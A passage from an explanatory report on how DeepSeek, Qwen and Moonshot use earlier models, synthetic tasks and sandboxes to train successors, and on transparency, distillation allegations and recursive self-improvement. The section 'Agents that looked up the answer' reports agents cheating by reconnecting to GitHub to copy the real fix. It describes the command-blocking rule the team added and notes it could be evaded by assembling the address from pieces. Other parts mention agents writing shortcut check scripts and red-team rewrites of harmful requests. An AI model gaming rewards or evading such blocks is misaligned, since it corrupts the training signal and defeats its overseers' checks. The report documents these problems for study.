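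This is rejection sampling again, as in R1's training data, but with a judge and a rubric in place of an answer key. Its weak point is the simulator. If the simulator accepts a date written as "Sat pm" when a real courier's system would require 2026-11-14, every successful recording may contain the wrong format, and nothing in the recordings will show the judge the error. Moonshot acknowledges that simulation has limits and adds real sandboxes, mainly for programming, where the code runs.

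The company reports that this data significantly improved K2's use of tools, but it has not published a version of K2 trained without the data for comparison. On Tau2-Bench, a test of tool use, K2 scored 66.1 per cent, compared with 67.6 for Claude 4 Opus and 48.8 for DeepSeek-V3. On ACEBench it scored 76.5, ahead of Claude 4 Opus and behind GPT-4.1. The ACEBench result deserves some caution because Moonshot modelled its pipeline on the method that ACEBench's creators used to generate data, so K2 may have practised on tasks that resemble the test.

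### Qwen3-Coder-Next: real projects with added bugs

Software tasks don't need a simulator, because a program can run in an isolated copy of a computer, called a sandbox, and behave as it would anywhere else. For K2's reinforcement learning, Moonshot collected large numbers of bug reports and code changes from GitHub and ran them with their tests in more than 10,000 sandboxes at once. The Qwen team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) gives more detail about how to make such tasks. Qwen3-Coder-Next is a programming agent with 80 billion parameters, of which it uses 3 billion at each step.

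Some of its tasks come from pull requests, in which programmers propose changes to a project's code. The team looked for requests that fixed a reported bug and split each into the broken code, the fix and the tests. An agent then packaged the project with everything it needs to run, and wrote a script that tells the broken version from the fixed one by running them.

This agent sometimes took shortcuts. The team doesn't describe them in detail, but a script could search the code for a line that appears only in the repaired version. That script would tell the two versions apart without testing anything, and it would reject a good repair that used different wording. The team filtered out scripts that did not work as tests and trained a dedicated model to build environments better. Another agent then removed ambiguous tasks, inconsistent environments and tests that did not match their task.

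The other tasks start from public collections of software projects that already run and have tests, including SWE-Smith and SWE-Rebench, and the pipeline inserts bugs into these projects. Suppose a shop's program gives free delivery on orders of £50 or more, and a model changes "at least 50" to "more than 50". An existing test with an order of exactly £50 now fails. The Qwen team keeps an inserted bug only if it makes existing tests fail and undoing the change makes them pass again. The pipeline also writes a description of the problem for the agent and withholds the test files that expose the bug, so the agent has to find the bug in the program.

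This process produced about 800,000 tasks in more than nine programming languages. The double check is good evidence that each bug is real and can be fixed. But it excludes any bug that the project's own tests would miss, and those bugs tend to be the ones that reach users. Pull requests fill some of that gap, because programmers often write a new test when they fix a bug that the old tests missed.

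When a shorter programming exercise had no tests, the team had its models write several candidate tests and several independent solutions, then kept the tests on which most solutions agreed, without anyone marking the answers. As with V3's repeated judgements, voting can't correct a mistake that most of the solutions share. For web pages, one model judged screenshots of the finished page, while another chose which buttons to click and which forms to fill in, and software carried out the clicks.

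### One teacher in six frameworks

The Qwen team used these tasks first in mid-training, a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning when the model trains on trillions more tokens chosen for its intended work. People wrote most of that text, including about 600 billion tokens of whole software projects. The team wanted to use only as much synthetic data as necessary, because too much can make a model narrow and its answers repetitive.

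To produce the recordings of agents at work, the team had Qwen3-Coder-480B, its previous large programming model, attempt the tasks inside six agent frameworks: SWE-agent, Mini-SWE-agent, OpenHands, Claude Code, Qwen Code and Terminus. A framework is a program that gives a model instructions, offers it tools and returns the results. The team then used fixed rules to remove recordings in which the model failed the task, never finished properly or wrote a malformed tool call.

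With more of this mid-training data, the new model did better on SWE-Bench Verified and SWE-Bench Multilingual, two tests built from real software bugs. The improvement was consistent when the team trained and tested the model in the same framework, but it carried over poorly to other frameworks. Training in OpenHands helped little in SWE-agent, while training in SWE-agent helped moderately in OpenHands.

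This is better evidence for model-written data than a comparison of two releases, because the team varied the amount of data and measured the score. It also shows that some of what the model learned was specific to one framework, such as how to open a file or submit an answer. The team found a similar effect with tool-call formats. With the same amount of data, a model that practised with more formats scored higher on SWE-Bench Verified. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning to train one model jointly across several versions of Claude Code, and across other frameworks including OpenCode and DeepSeek's own. Performance rose in both cases as training continued.

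Qwen3-Coder-Next outscored its teacher on some tests. On Aider-Polyglot, which covers code editing in several languages, it scored 66.2 per cent, compared with 60.4 for the teacher and 52.9 for the general model it was trained from. The teacher scored higher on FullStackBench's English questions, with 62.5 against 60.6. The smaller Qwen3 and R1 models, by contrast, scored below their teachers in mathematics. The gains can't be credited to the recordings alone, because the team also trained specialist versions of Qwen3-Coder-Next, some by reinforcement learning against tests, and distilled them into the final model.

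The teacher also rewrote untidy web pages as clean text. A model trained on the clean text scored 63.1 per cent on EvalPlus, a programming test, compared with 54.4 per cent for a model trained without it. When the team asked for pages in the style of Wikipedia, the teacher sometimes invented references and web addresses, so the team limited it to rewriting that kept the original content.

### Agents that looked up the answer

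For reinforcement learning on software repair, the Qwen team measured how often a model solved each task, then dropped tasks that were too easy and failures that seemed to come from faulty tasks. The team judged success by the final result and added penalties for malformed tool calls and for attempts that ran past a fixed number of steps. During training, the average attempt grew from 50 steps to 130, which the team takes as a sign that the model had learned to persist with longer jobs.

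Some agents found an easier way to succeed, which was to copy the real repair. Git, the program that most projects use to record changes to their code, can keep a project's later history, which may include that repair. This leak was already known, and the team removed branches, tags and links to outside copies of the project before training began.

As the model improved, agents learned to restore what the team had removed, either by reconnecting the project to GitHub or by downloading a fresh copy with its history. The team could not cut off the network, because agents need it to install software and read documentation. Instead, it wrote a rule that blocks any command containing both the address of a code repository and a word such as "git" or "curl", and tells the agent why. After reading recordings by hand, the team concluded that the rule had effectively ended the cheating.

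The rule checks the text of a command, so an agent that assembled the address from pieces might still get past it. Good tests were also not enough, because they measured the repair correctly but the environment let the agent reach the solution. A rising score during training can therefore mean that agents are getting better at programming or better at finding existing solutions, and the team could tell which only by looking at what the agents did.

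### DSec, the system that runs DeepSeek's environments

An environment is stored as a set of files and instructions. A running copy is called a sandbox, an isolated space where an agent can delete files or crash programs without harming anything outside. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the number and variety of training environments grew so quickly between V3 and V4 that DeepSeek built its own platform, DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec).

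Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, describe four kinds of sandbox, since stronger isolation costs memory and time:

| Sandbox | Typical work |
|---|---|
| Ready-made container for short jobs | Contest problems, small programs for graphics chips |
| Container, which shares the core of its host's operating system | Software repair, general use of tools |
| MicroVM, a small virtual computer with its own core | Security tasks, operating a computer |
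| Full virtual machine | Android, games and other software that needs a complete system |

The platform sets up the project and its tools in each sandbox, the agent works there, and a test then checks the result. The sandbox is mostly idle during the agent's work, while the model writes each action. About 90 per cent of sandboxes use at most 5 per cent of the processor time they request, so DeepSeek can run up to 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on one machine. Half of the containers last longer than 17 minutes, and 1 per cent last more than three hours.

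The platform also has to store many different environments. In one week of early 2026, containers used 11,266 basic systems and 102,171 workspaces, each consisting of a project's code and the software it needs. MicroVMs used another 53,590 workspaces. DSec stores the basic system, the workspace and the tools as separate layers and combines them when a sandbox starts, so changing a shared tool takes one rebuild. If DeepSeek packed everything an agent needs into one file per task, the same change across 1,000 workspaces would take 1,000 rebuilds. DSec also loads data only when programs need it, because a typical sandbox reads between 4 and 13 per cent of its files.

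Interruptions are harder to handle for agents than for written answers. To resume an essay, DeepSeek needs only the tokens generated so far. An agent halfway through a repair has also changed files, installed software and started services, and DSec has to preserve these changes while other jobs use the GPUs.

One DSec unit has about 160 machines and runs around 3 million sandboxes on a typical day, with as many as 380,000 open at the same time. A training job may request 32,000 sandboxes at once. Training V4.1 raised demand to millions of simultaneous sandboxes, and DeepSeek met it by adding units.

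DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash team also frequently saw agents attempt reward hacking or crash their environments by accident, and it lists containing increasingly capable agents among the main difficulties at this scale. DSec keeps the sandboxes on a separate network from the servers that train the model, with one controlled route between them. It can also set network rules for each task. In an example from Huang and colleagues, an agent can download Python packages but not JavaScript ones.

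### Kimi K3 and AgentENV

Moonshot's counterpart for K3 is AgentENV. In the abstract of its K3 report, Moonshot mentions reinforcement learning on agent tasks of up to a million tokens, with sandboxes that keep their state. The commentary *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* reports that 51.2 million sandboxes were created across training and evaluation, and that saving a sandbox's state took 133 milliseconds and restoring it took 49. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, another commentary on Substack, gives 51 million and names AgentENV as the software behind them. Both draw on Moonshot's report, so their agreement makes a copying error unlikely but doesn't confirm Moonshot's count.

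Saving and restoring sandboxes quickly matters for long tasks, because an agent that works through a million tokens spends much of its time waiting for the model to generate them. If the system can do both in a fraction of a second, it doesn't have to keep the sandbox in memory during those waits.

kvcache-ai's *AgentENV*, the project's own description, reports that it has scaled to 1.5 million images in production. An image is a stored starting state from which the system can create any number of sandboxes. AgentENV gives every sandbox its own operating-system core and file system, according to Open Source For You, and the code is under the MIT licence.

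### What the large numbers count

The reports contain many impressive totals, but they measure different things:

| Figure | What it counts | Where the content came from |
|---|---|---|
| Over 20,000 (Kimi K2) | Tool descriptions | Models invented them |
| Over 3,000 (Kimi K2) | Tool descriptions | People wrote them for real services |
| About 800,000 (Qwen3-Coder-Next) | Tasks | Models and fixed rules put bugs into real projects |
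| 155,761 in one week (DSec) | Workspaces | Task-specific code and software, with no breakdown by author |
| 1.5 million (AgentENV) | Stored starting states | No breakdown by author |
| 51.2 million (Kimi K3) | Sandboxes created | Running copies |

Only the 20,000 tools are entirely synthetic. In Qwen's tasks, a model may have written the bug and the bug report, while people wrote the program and its tests. The workspace, image and sandbox totals measure the size of the infrastructure, not whether people or models wrote its contents.

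Each attempt at a task needs a fresh sandbox, so sandbox totals grow quickly. Under GRPO, a task with sixteen attempts uses sixteen sandboxes, and repeating it later in training uses sixteen more. If all 1.5 million of AgentENV's images had been used for K3, each would have produced about 34 sandboxes on average. Moonshot's sandbox total could therefore have come from far fewer distinct tasks.

### The work that people still do

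People, many of them outside these companies, supply most of the seed material. Open-source programmers wrote the projects, bug reports, fixes and tests that Qwen3-Coder-Next learned from, as well as the real tools in K2's collection. Moonshot also searched K2's pre-training text for human-written tests to make sure that synthetic programming problems gave correct rewards.

Employees decide what to generate. At Moonshot, they chose which kinds of task the pipelines would cover, and the data team wrote complicated instructions and rubrics by hand to train K2 to follow instructions. For safety training, people wrote the first set of harmful requests, on subjects such as violence and fraud. An attacking model then rewrote them to get past K2's defences, while a judge recorded whether it succeeded. The Qwen team chose the public collections, set the conditions that a bug must meet, and designed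 the penalties and the rule against downloading answers.

Checking has become the most automated step. Running the tests settles most questions about software, and a model judges most of the rest. People still take part, but the reports don't give their share of the work. Moonshot mentions human annotation and a mix of human and model judges for its fine-tuning data, but only a model judge for its tool-use pipeline. The Qwen team inspected an unspecified number of recordings by hand.

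Staff can't have checked a large share of Qwen's 800,000 tasks by hand. Five minutes on each would take about 67,000 hours, or more than thirty years of full-time work for one person. They can realistically read a sample and correct the rules that produced it. This catches faults that are common or that cause a sudden change in the scores. A rare fault, such as a complaint that describes the wrong bug, can stay in the training set as long as the tests still pass when the agent undoes the change.

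## How much of this can an outsider check?

Qwen's engineers can read a sample of their 800,000 tasks, but outsiders can read one only if the developer publishes it. Outsiders can use open weights to measure how well V4 or K3 performs, but they can't tell from the score how many examples the filters removed, or how much worse the model would have been without the earlier model's help.

### What the developers publish

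The table compares DeepSeek-V4, Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3. It omits newer models from DeepSeek and Alibaba because DeepSeek published a model card and a long technical report for V4, and Alibaba hasn't released the weights of the Qwen4-Max Preview.

| | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.8-Max | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, MIT licence | Yes, within a week of launch | Yes, Moonshot's own licence |
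| Code | Yes, but not the whole training system | No training code at launch | Six repositories, including the sandbox platform |
| Training data | Not released | Not released | Not released |
| Data quantities | 32 to 33 trillion pre-training tokens, with no breakdown | Undisclosed at launch | Counts of sandboxes and images |
| Prompts | Tool-call format and one instruction for long reasoning, but no grading rubrics | Undisclosed at launch | Task-writing method in outline |
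| Reward models | Method described | Undisclosed at launch | Method described |
| Compute | No total in the training sections | Undisclosed at launch | Efficiency relative to K2 |
| Human labour | A "minimal set" of annotations, with no number | Undisclosed at launch | People helped annotate agent recordings |

DeepSeek used to be more open about compute. It reported 2.788 million GPU-hours for V3's main training run, and the R1 figures came later.

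DeepSeek (2026) says in V4's model card that the question-and-answer pairs used in post-training came from its research team, and that a small portion may draw on what users typed. *DeepSeek-V4* gives much more detail, including the model's role as its own judge, but omits the rubrics. Outsiders can ask the released V4 to grade essays and see whether it prefers long or flattering ones. But specialist models did the grading during training, and without access to them nobody outside DeepSeek can tell whether the final model grades the same way.

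Moonshot released more of its engineering. The third-party *Research Notes & Open-Source Capability Inventory* lists attention kernels, a library for spreading the model across chips, and the sandbox platform, all under permissive licences. K3 wrote two of the released repositories, which Moonshot labels as demonstrations. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 License* (2026) covers the weights and the inference and training code, and is more restrictive. Despite these releases, Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* concludes that nobody could reproduce the pipeline from scratch, because Moonshot published its data collection methods but not the datasets.

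### The gaps that matter most

To judge self-training, an outsider would most want a controlled comparison. The developer would train the successor twice with equal computing power, once with the earlier model's material and once without. This would be very expensive for a model the size of V4, but a small model would be enough. Moonshot ran such a test for rewritten encyclopedia text, and the Qwen team varied the amount of agent recordings. None of the three developers has published such a comparison for a whole pipeline.

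Published rejection rates would also help. According to Neurohive, specialised models from earlier Kimi generations wrote the agent recordings for K3's fine-tuning, and Moonshot then checked the recordings in several stages. If the checks rejected 95 per cent of them, most of the quality came from the checking, but if they rejected 5 per cent, the earlier models were already good at the work. The description fits either case, so it doesn't show how much the earlier models contributed.

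DeepSeek probably holds much of the missing evidence. Its sandbox platform, DSec, logs in order every command an agent runs and its result, and engineers can use the log to replay any past session. An auditor with access to the log could count failed attempts, look for copied answers, and compare the agents' behaviour with their scores.

A university project shows how much a developer can publish. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. The team released six models with up to 375 billion parameters, along with 380 checkpoints saved during training, logs from 58 training runs, 17 code repositories and 21.6 terabytes of training data. Outsiders can read the roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text in the pre-training data. For the later stages, the team released the programs that generate the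 data, so others can regenerate it.

### How American laboratories compare

The leading American laboratories generally publish less about how they train their models than DeepSeek, Qwen and Moonshot do. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing competition and safety. It released more about gpt-oss, the open-weight models it launched in August 2025. OpenAI said the larger one took 2.1 million GPU-hours to train, but it kept the training data private.

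Anthropic doesn't release the weights of its Claude models. Its system cards report safety tests at much greater length than DeepSeek's model card and list broad types of training data, such as web pages, licensed material, contractors' work and data that Anthropic generated internally. That last category is too broad to show how much Anthropic uses its models in the ways that Qwen used Qwen2.5 to train Qwen3.

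The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scored companies on 100 indicators in December 2025. Anthropic got 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26. The index also covers usage policies and effects on society, so a company can outscore DeepSeek while publishing less about post-training. Some American developers are far more open than any of these five. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, publishes the data, code and intermediate checkpoints of its Olmo models.

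### Peer review of R1

R1 has had more formal outside scrutiny than the other models in these pipelines. Eight specialists reviewed the paper before Nature published it in September 2025, and the journal released their reports and DeepSeek's replies alongside it. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek responded by toning down descriptions that made the model sound human and adding technical detail, including the kinds of data it had used.

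Outsiders can find the clearest account of R1's cold-start examples in the published supplement. DeepSeek also released samples of its fine-tuning data and reinforcement-learning questions.

The reviewers could find contradictions and ask for missing details, but they didn't repeat the training run. They had to take DeepSeek's word for how many corrections the annotators made and what the full dataset contained. The review also covered only R1. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot released their reports on V4, Qwen3 and K3 without prior journal review.

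### Attempts to reproduce R1

Researchers began trying to reproduce R1 within days of its release, mostly at a much smaller scale. In January 2025, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley applied reinforcement learning to a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, using a number puzzle with checkable answers. The model learned to search for solutions and check them, and the team reported spending less than $30. The experiment reproduced the basic effect on an easy task, but it provides little evidence about competition mathematics.

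Hugging Face, the model-sharing company, started a project called Open-R1 the same month because DeepSeek had released neither its training code nor its data. The project had R1 solve mathematics problems, checked the solutions, and published about 220,000 problems with R1's reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on this set performed nearly as well as the same-sized model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's examples. Open-R1 thus reproduced the last step of DeepSeek's work, training small models on R1's output. Because it used R1 as the teacher, it didn't show that anyone else could build R1 itself.

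The closest outside test of DeepSeek's reinforcement learning is *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. DeepSeek had reported 47 per cent on AIME 2024 after training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone. Yu and colleagues started from the Qwen2.5 base model of the same size and reached only 30 per cent with plain GRPO. They then made several changes, including dropping questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, because GRPO learns nothing from those. That change raised the score from 42 to 50 per cent, and the finished method beat DeepSeek's result in about half as many steps.

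An independent team got a similar gain without any examples of reasoning, which supports DeepSeek's main claim. The 17-point gap between the two teams' GRPO results suggests that the published recipe left out details that mattered, but some of the gap may come from the data, because the teams used different problems.

Open weights also let outsiders test the models directly. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Liu and colleagues gave mathematics problems to V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek made R1-Zero, and found that it sometimes reconsidered its own steps before any reinforcement learning. Training evidently made this behavior much more common but didn't create it. This test was possible only because DeepSeek had released the base model as well as the finished ones. Moonshot also released both for Kimi K2, so outsiders can measure the overall effect of its post-training.

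### Other laboratories, similar recipes

Upstage, a South Korean company, used a merging method similar to that of V4 and K3 for Solar Open 2, a model with 250 billion parameters. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a single student model that learned from twelve specialists. In Upstage's tests, Solar Open 2 scored higher than open models of comparable size on MMLU-Pro and LiveCodeBench. So the method works outside the companies that made it well known. However, because Solar Open 2 also had a new architecture and new data, its scores don't show how much the merging contributed.

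*K2-Horizon*, from the Abu Dhabi team, bears on DeepSeek's claim that averaging parameters damages a model's skills. For its largest model, the team trained five specialists by reinforcement learning and combined their parameters directly. The merge took a few minutes and, by the team's own account, kept most of each specialist's gains. The team then fixed remaining weaknesses with more fine-tuning. It used distillation from several teachers only for its smallest model, which has 0.9 billion parameters. DeepSeek's method may still lose less skill, but neither team has published a direct comparison of the two methods.

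Both projects also used a great deal of model-written pre-training text. Upstage's mixture was 60 per cent synthetic. The company compared it with its old mixture by training a 10-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of each, and the new mixture gave better results on every group of benchmarks. Upstage had also changed its filtering and the balance of subjects, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of synthetic text.

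Upstage did run a controlled test of a different way for a model to help its successor. It copied 5.69 billion parameters, about 2.3 per cent of the total, from its previous model into the new one and set the rest at random. A slightly smaller trial model started this way reached a given level of prediction error after 12.6 billion tokens, compared with 21.5 billion for one started fully at random. This is clear evidence that copying the parameters helped early in training. But the difference of 8.9 billion tokens is less than a thousandth of the 12 trillion that Upstage used for pre-training, and the trial doesn't show whether the advantage lasted.

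### Whose models?

The developers' reports mostly support the phrase "their own models", because they name the company's own earlier models for much of the work.

The exceptions are harder to assess. They include the unnamed models that rewrote text and invented tools for K2, and the experimental DeepSeek judge built on Google's Gemma. Web pages also bring in text written by other companies' models. For K3, Moonshot's agents searched the web for papers, blog posts and code repositories, and a model turned these into practice tasks. ChatGPT or Claude probably wrote some of that material, whether or not Moonshot wanted it.

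In late January 2025, days after R1's release, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence that groups linked to DeepSeek had distilled its models, which its terms of service forbid. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, had noticed large amounts of data leaving through OpenAI's service in autumn 2024 and suspected a link to DeepSeek. OpenAI didn't publish its evidence. In a memo to the US House of Representatives' committee on competition with China on 12 February 2026, it alleged that DeepSeek was still trying to train on the output of American models.

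Anthropic gave figures on 23 February 2026. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude:

| Company | Alleged exchanges | What Anthropic says the company sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading against rubrics |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agent work, tool use, coding and computer vision |
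| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic said it had linked the accounts to the companies through network addresses, account data and information from other firms. It didn't release the underlying records, so the accusation is no easier for outsiders to check than the pipelines are.

### The developers' answers

DeepSeek's fullest answer concerns R1. It denied that R1 had copied reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, and told Nature's reviewers that it had not deliberately added AI-written text to V3-Base's pre-training data and that any such text came from web pages.

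There are good reasons to believe that R1 didn't learn its reasoning from OpenAI's models. V3-Base's training data ended in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1, and OpenAI hid o1's full chain of thought from users. Independent teams have since produced similar gains with reinforcement learning alone. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who reviewed the R1 paper and worked on Open-R1, told Nature that he couldn't be completely sure, but that the replications suggested DeepSeek's recipe didn't need OpenAI's examples.

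DeepSeek's answer covers one model and one kind of data, copied reasoning. Anthropic's allegation concerns Claude and includes grading, which that answer doesn't address. In February 2026, the three Chinese companies did not immediately respond to reporters' questions about Anthropic's claims.

The suspicion about K3 is more indirect. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggests that the model's weak results in cybersecurity and mathematics could be signs of distillation. The theory fits cybersecurity fairly well, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's models refuse many such requests, which would leave a student model with few examples to copy. It fits mathematics less well, since those models readily answer mathematical questions. The pattern could also come from Moonshot concentrating its reinforcement learning on coding and agent work.

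### How much could the alleged data have mattered?

If each of DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges contained 5,000 tokens, the total would be 750 million, or about one token for every 44,000 in V4-Pro's pre-training set. The same amount could have a much larger effect in post-training, which uses far less data. R1's main fine-tuning set, for example, was less than six times that size.

Moonshot's alleged 3.4 million exchanges are harder to convert into a number of training examples, because an agent may need a separate exchange for each step of a job. At 50 steps per job, they would make 68,000 complete recordings. Moonshot said K2's own tool pipeline could produce tens of thousands. If the allegation is true and Moonshot trained on most of the material, Claude could have contributed as much as that pipeline did. Anthropic's figures don't show how much of the material the companies kept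 or which models, if any, were trained on it.

The teacher's source matters because a stronger teacher can produce a large gain even if the student's developer has improved nothing itself. Qwen3-8B, for example, became much better at mathematics by learning from a larger Qwen3 model. If it had learned from a rival's model, its scores would have looked much the same to an outsider, but the gain would have shown only that the smaller model could catch up with that rival, not that Qwen could improve its own successor.

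Grading raises the same problem. If V4 had learned to grade partly from Claude's judgements, part of that skill would have come from Anthropic. Nothing published shows that this happened.

Imitation alone probably doesn't explain everything K3 can do. In Moonshot's tests, it scored seven points above Claude Fable 5 on SWE-Marathon, a set of long programming tasks. Neurohive notes that Anthropic's model ran with fallback behaviours enabled, so the comparison is less exact. A model can learn from a teacher's examples and then surpass the teacher by practising on problems with checkable answers, as Qwen3 did with QwQ-32B. Outsiders can't tell how much of K3's ability came from practice and how much from examples, or who wrote all of those examples.

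## Do these pipelines amount to AI improving AI?

Even if Moonshot's own models had written all of K3's training data, AI would be improving AI only in a weak sense, by helping people build a better model. Recursive self-improvement, the strong sense, also requires each successor to be better at making the next improvement. Conitzer (2026) writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that this idea was abstract until recently, but that today's systems can program, use tools and do research well enough to make it seem plausible.

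Researchers also use "self-improvement" for much smaller things than AI carrying out AI research. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, the term can also mean revising a single answer, training on self-generated data, or rewriting an agent's own code. Most of the work at DeepSeek, Qwen and Moonshot is training on self-generated data.

A higher test score supports only the weak sense. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, separate claims about a finished system from claims about the process that made it. They examined 90 studies whose authors call their own systems recursively self-improving. By a generous standard, 90 per cent of the studies tested the finished system on something beyond its development tasks. Only 22 per cent checked two or more complete reruns of the process, which would help rule out a lucky run.

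The reports on V4, Qwen3 and K3 also deal mainly with finished systems. Four tests help to judge the process behind them:

1. Inheritance: does a gain in one model pass to its successor?
2. Control: who chooses the goals, data and evaluations?
3. Signal: does a better model produce better training material and grades than the model before it?
4. Speed: does each cycle need less time or computing power than the last one for the same gain?

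### What the successor inherits

All three developers have evidence that new models can inherit abilities from earlier ones. Written examples passed most of one R1 version's programming gains on to the next version. Qwen3-Coder-Next got better at repairing software by training on recordings of its predecessor at work. Kimi K2 gained from training on rewritten articles, though a Kimi model may not have done the rewriting.

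*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of research on robots, uses "self-evolution" for changes that a system produces from its own experience and keeps for later use. It reserves "recursive self-improvement" for systems that also revise the improver, the procedure that produces the gains. In the Chinese pipelines, the improver includes the prompts, filters, reward rules and training schedules, most of which engineers designed.

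### New post-training for V4-Flash

DeepSeek's V4-Flash allows a cleaner comparison than most pairs of releases because the company says it redid only the post-training between the April preview and the official version, which entered public testing on 31 July 2026. The model's structure and size stayed the same, according to DeepSeek's change log, which the Chinese news site ifeng quotes in an article on DeepSeek-V4. Caixin Global's *DeepSeek Releases Official V4 Flash Model as China's AI Race Intensifies* (2026) reports that DeepSeek credits the gains entirely to the new post-training.

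The gain was large by an outside measure. *New Deepseek Flash model matches OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna* (Joos, 2026) reports that the new version scored 50 on the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, ten points more than the April version. Its rating on GDPval, a test of office work, rose from 1,189 to 1,559 Elo points. On the usual Elo scale, a 370-point gap means the new version should win about nine in ten comparisons with the April version.

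DeepSeek's own scores rose more sharply but are harder to interpret. 鉅亨網's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash正式API上線！ Agent能力暴漲6倍 價格僅Claude 1/90* reports a rise from 7.3 to 54.4 on DeepSWE, a programming test. The article first compares the new model with the larger V4-Pro preview, then with "the preview", so the 7.3 may not be V4-Flash's earlier score. On Terminal Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, the retrained Flash scored 82.7 and the V4-Pro preview 72.1, although Flash has less than a fifth as many parameters.

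This is good evidence that post-training matters a great deal, and DeepSeek used models most heavily in that stage of V4's training. But DeepSeek did not explain how the new round differed from the old one, as DeepLearning.AI's *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* points out. DeepSeek may have used a larger V4 model as a teacher, bought more computing time, or had its engineers build better environments. The preview may also have written or graded the new training material. Only some of these changes would count as AI improving AI, and the scores can't show which ones DeepSeek made.

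### Who sets the direction

People set the direction at all three companies, from choosing V4's specialists to deciding what kinds of task K2's pipelines produced. A researcher quoted in Der Spiegel (2026) makes a similar point about AI development generally, saying that people still decide which part of the code today's models should improve. A truly self-learning system, the researcher says, would need only one broad instruction, which it would break down into smaller tasks.

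*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a September 2026 paper, offers a finer scale that divides the path to recursive self-improvement into five stages, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*. Its authors include researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) lists what the AI comes to control along the way, and the table shows that list beside the closest examples from the Chinese pipelines.

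| Stage | What the AI does | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Execution | Carries out an improvement procedure that people designed | Qwen2.5 writes textbook passages for Qwen3 |
| 2. Strategy | Chooses how to improve | K3 decides how to make a kernel faster |
| 3. Experience | Works out what new information or practice it needs | Moonshot's agents search the web for material to turn into K3's practice tasks |
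| 4. Adaptation in use | Adjusts to changes after release | None described |
| 5. Inherited mechanisms | Improves the methods of improvement themselves | None described |

The pipelines are mainly at stage 1, with some elements of stages 2 and 3. In the kernel example, the model chooses a strategy for improving the software that runs it, but its own abilities stay the same. In the web-search example, the agents choose which pages to read, but Moonshot's staff had already decided that K3 needed practice at web search. Stage 4 would require a model that keeps learning from its users' work. DeepSeek's October update to V4.1-Flash doesn't meet that requirement because it came from a training run that the company started.

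A system can score higher on this scale while changing less of itself. Bai, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, had a language model write control programs for a simulated robot, run them, study the failures and repair the code. They place their system at the first three stages but not the fifth, because the model's weights, prompts and tools never changed. The Chinese developers produce new weights, but their models control less of the process.

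The five-stage paper has not been peer-reviewed and gives no timetable. It describes progress as likely to be easier in software engineering than in robotics or scientific discovery. In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, the Oxford researcher Kayla Blomquist says the paper describes a gradual handover, so there may never be an obvious last model that people built.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also puts AI that improves itself further in the future. In ifeng's account, he compares progress towards general AI to climbing stairs. Language models came first, then chains of thought, and agents are this year's step. The next step is continual learning, in which a model accumulates experience as a person does, and self-iteration comes after that.

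### Whether a better model is a better teacher

A stronger model can improve the training signal by solving more problems. Suppose one model solves a certain kind of problem one time in ten, and its successor one time in two. To collect 1,000 correct solutions, a developer needs about 10,000 attempts from the older model but only about 2,000 from the newer one. The newer model may also solve problems that the older one never could, which gives the developer new training examples.

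Grading without an answer key is less certain to improve. Running DeepSeek's GRM judges repeatedly helped more than making them larger, so a bigger model isn't necessarily a better judge. Chen and colleagues also cite a study of self-play in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers, while the model's accuracy on hidden questions with exact answers stayed the same.

The direct way to find out is what Chen and colleagues call a swap test. Researchers give an earlier improver and a later one the same starting model and the same budget, then compare the successors that they produce. For Moonshot, the test could work like this:

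1. Make two copies of one small open model.
2. Have K2 write the exercises, grade the answers and build the environments for the first copy.
3. Have K3 do the same work for the second copy, with the same amount of computing.
4. Test both copies on tasks that neither K2 nor K3 wrote or grades.

Suppose both copies start at 40 per cent. If K2's student reaches 50 and K3's reaches 54, K3 is the better teacher by four points. If K4 later beat K3 by six points under the same conditions, the advantage would be growing, as the strong sense of the phrase requires.

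Few researchers have run this test. Chen and colleagues found 26 studies that claimed a better improvement procedure. Of these, 23 reported some related comparison, but only four compared earlier and later procedures from the same starting point on the same budget. The published accounts of DeepSeek's, Qwen's and Moonshot's pipelines describe no swap test. They show that older models can teach, and in some cases that a student can overtake its teacher, but not that each generation teaches better than the last.

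### Software, chips and research

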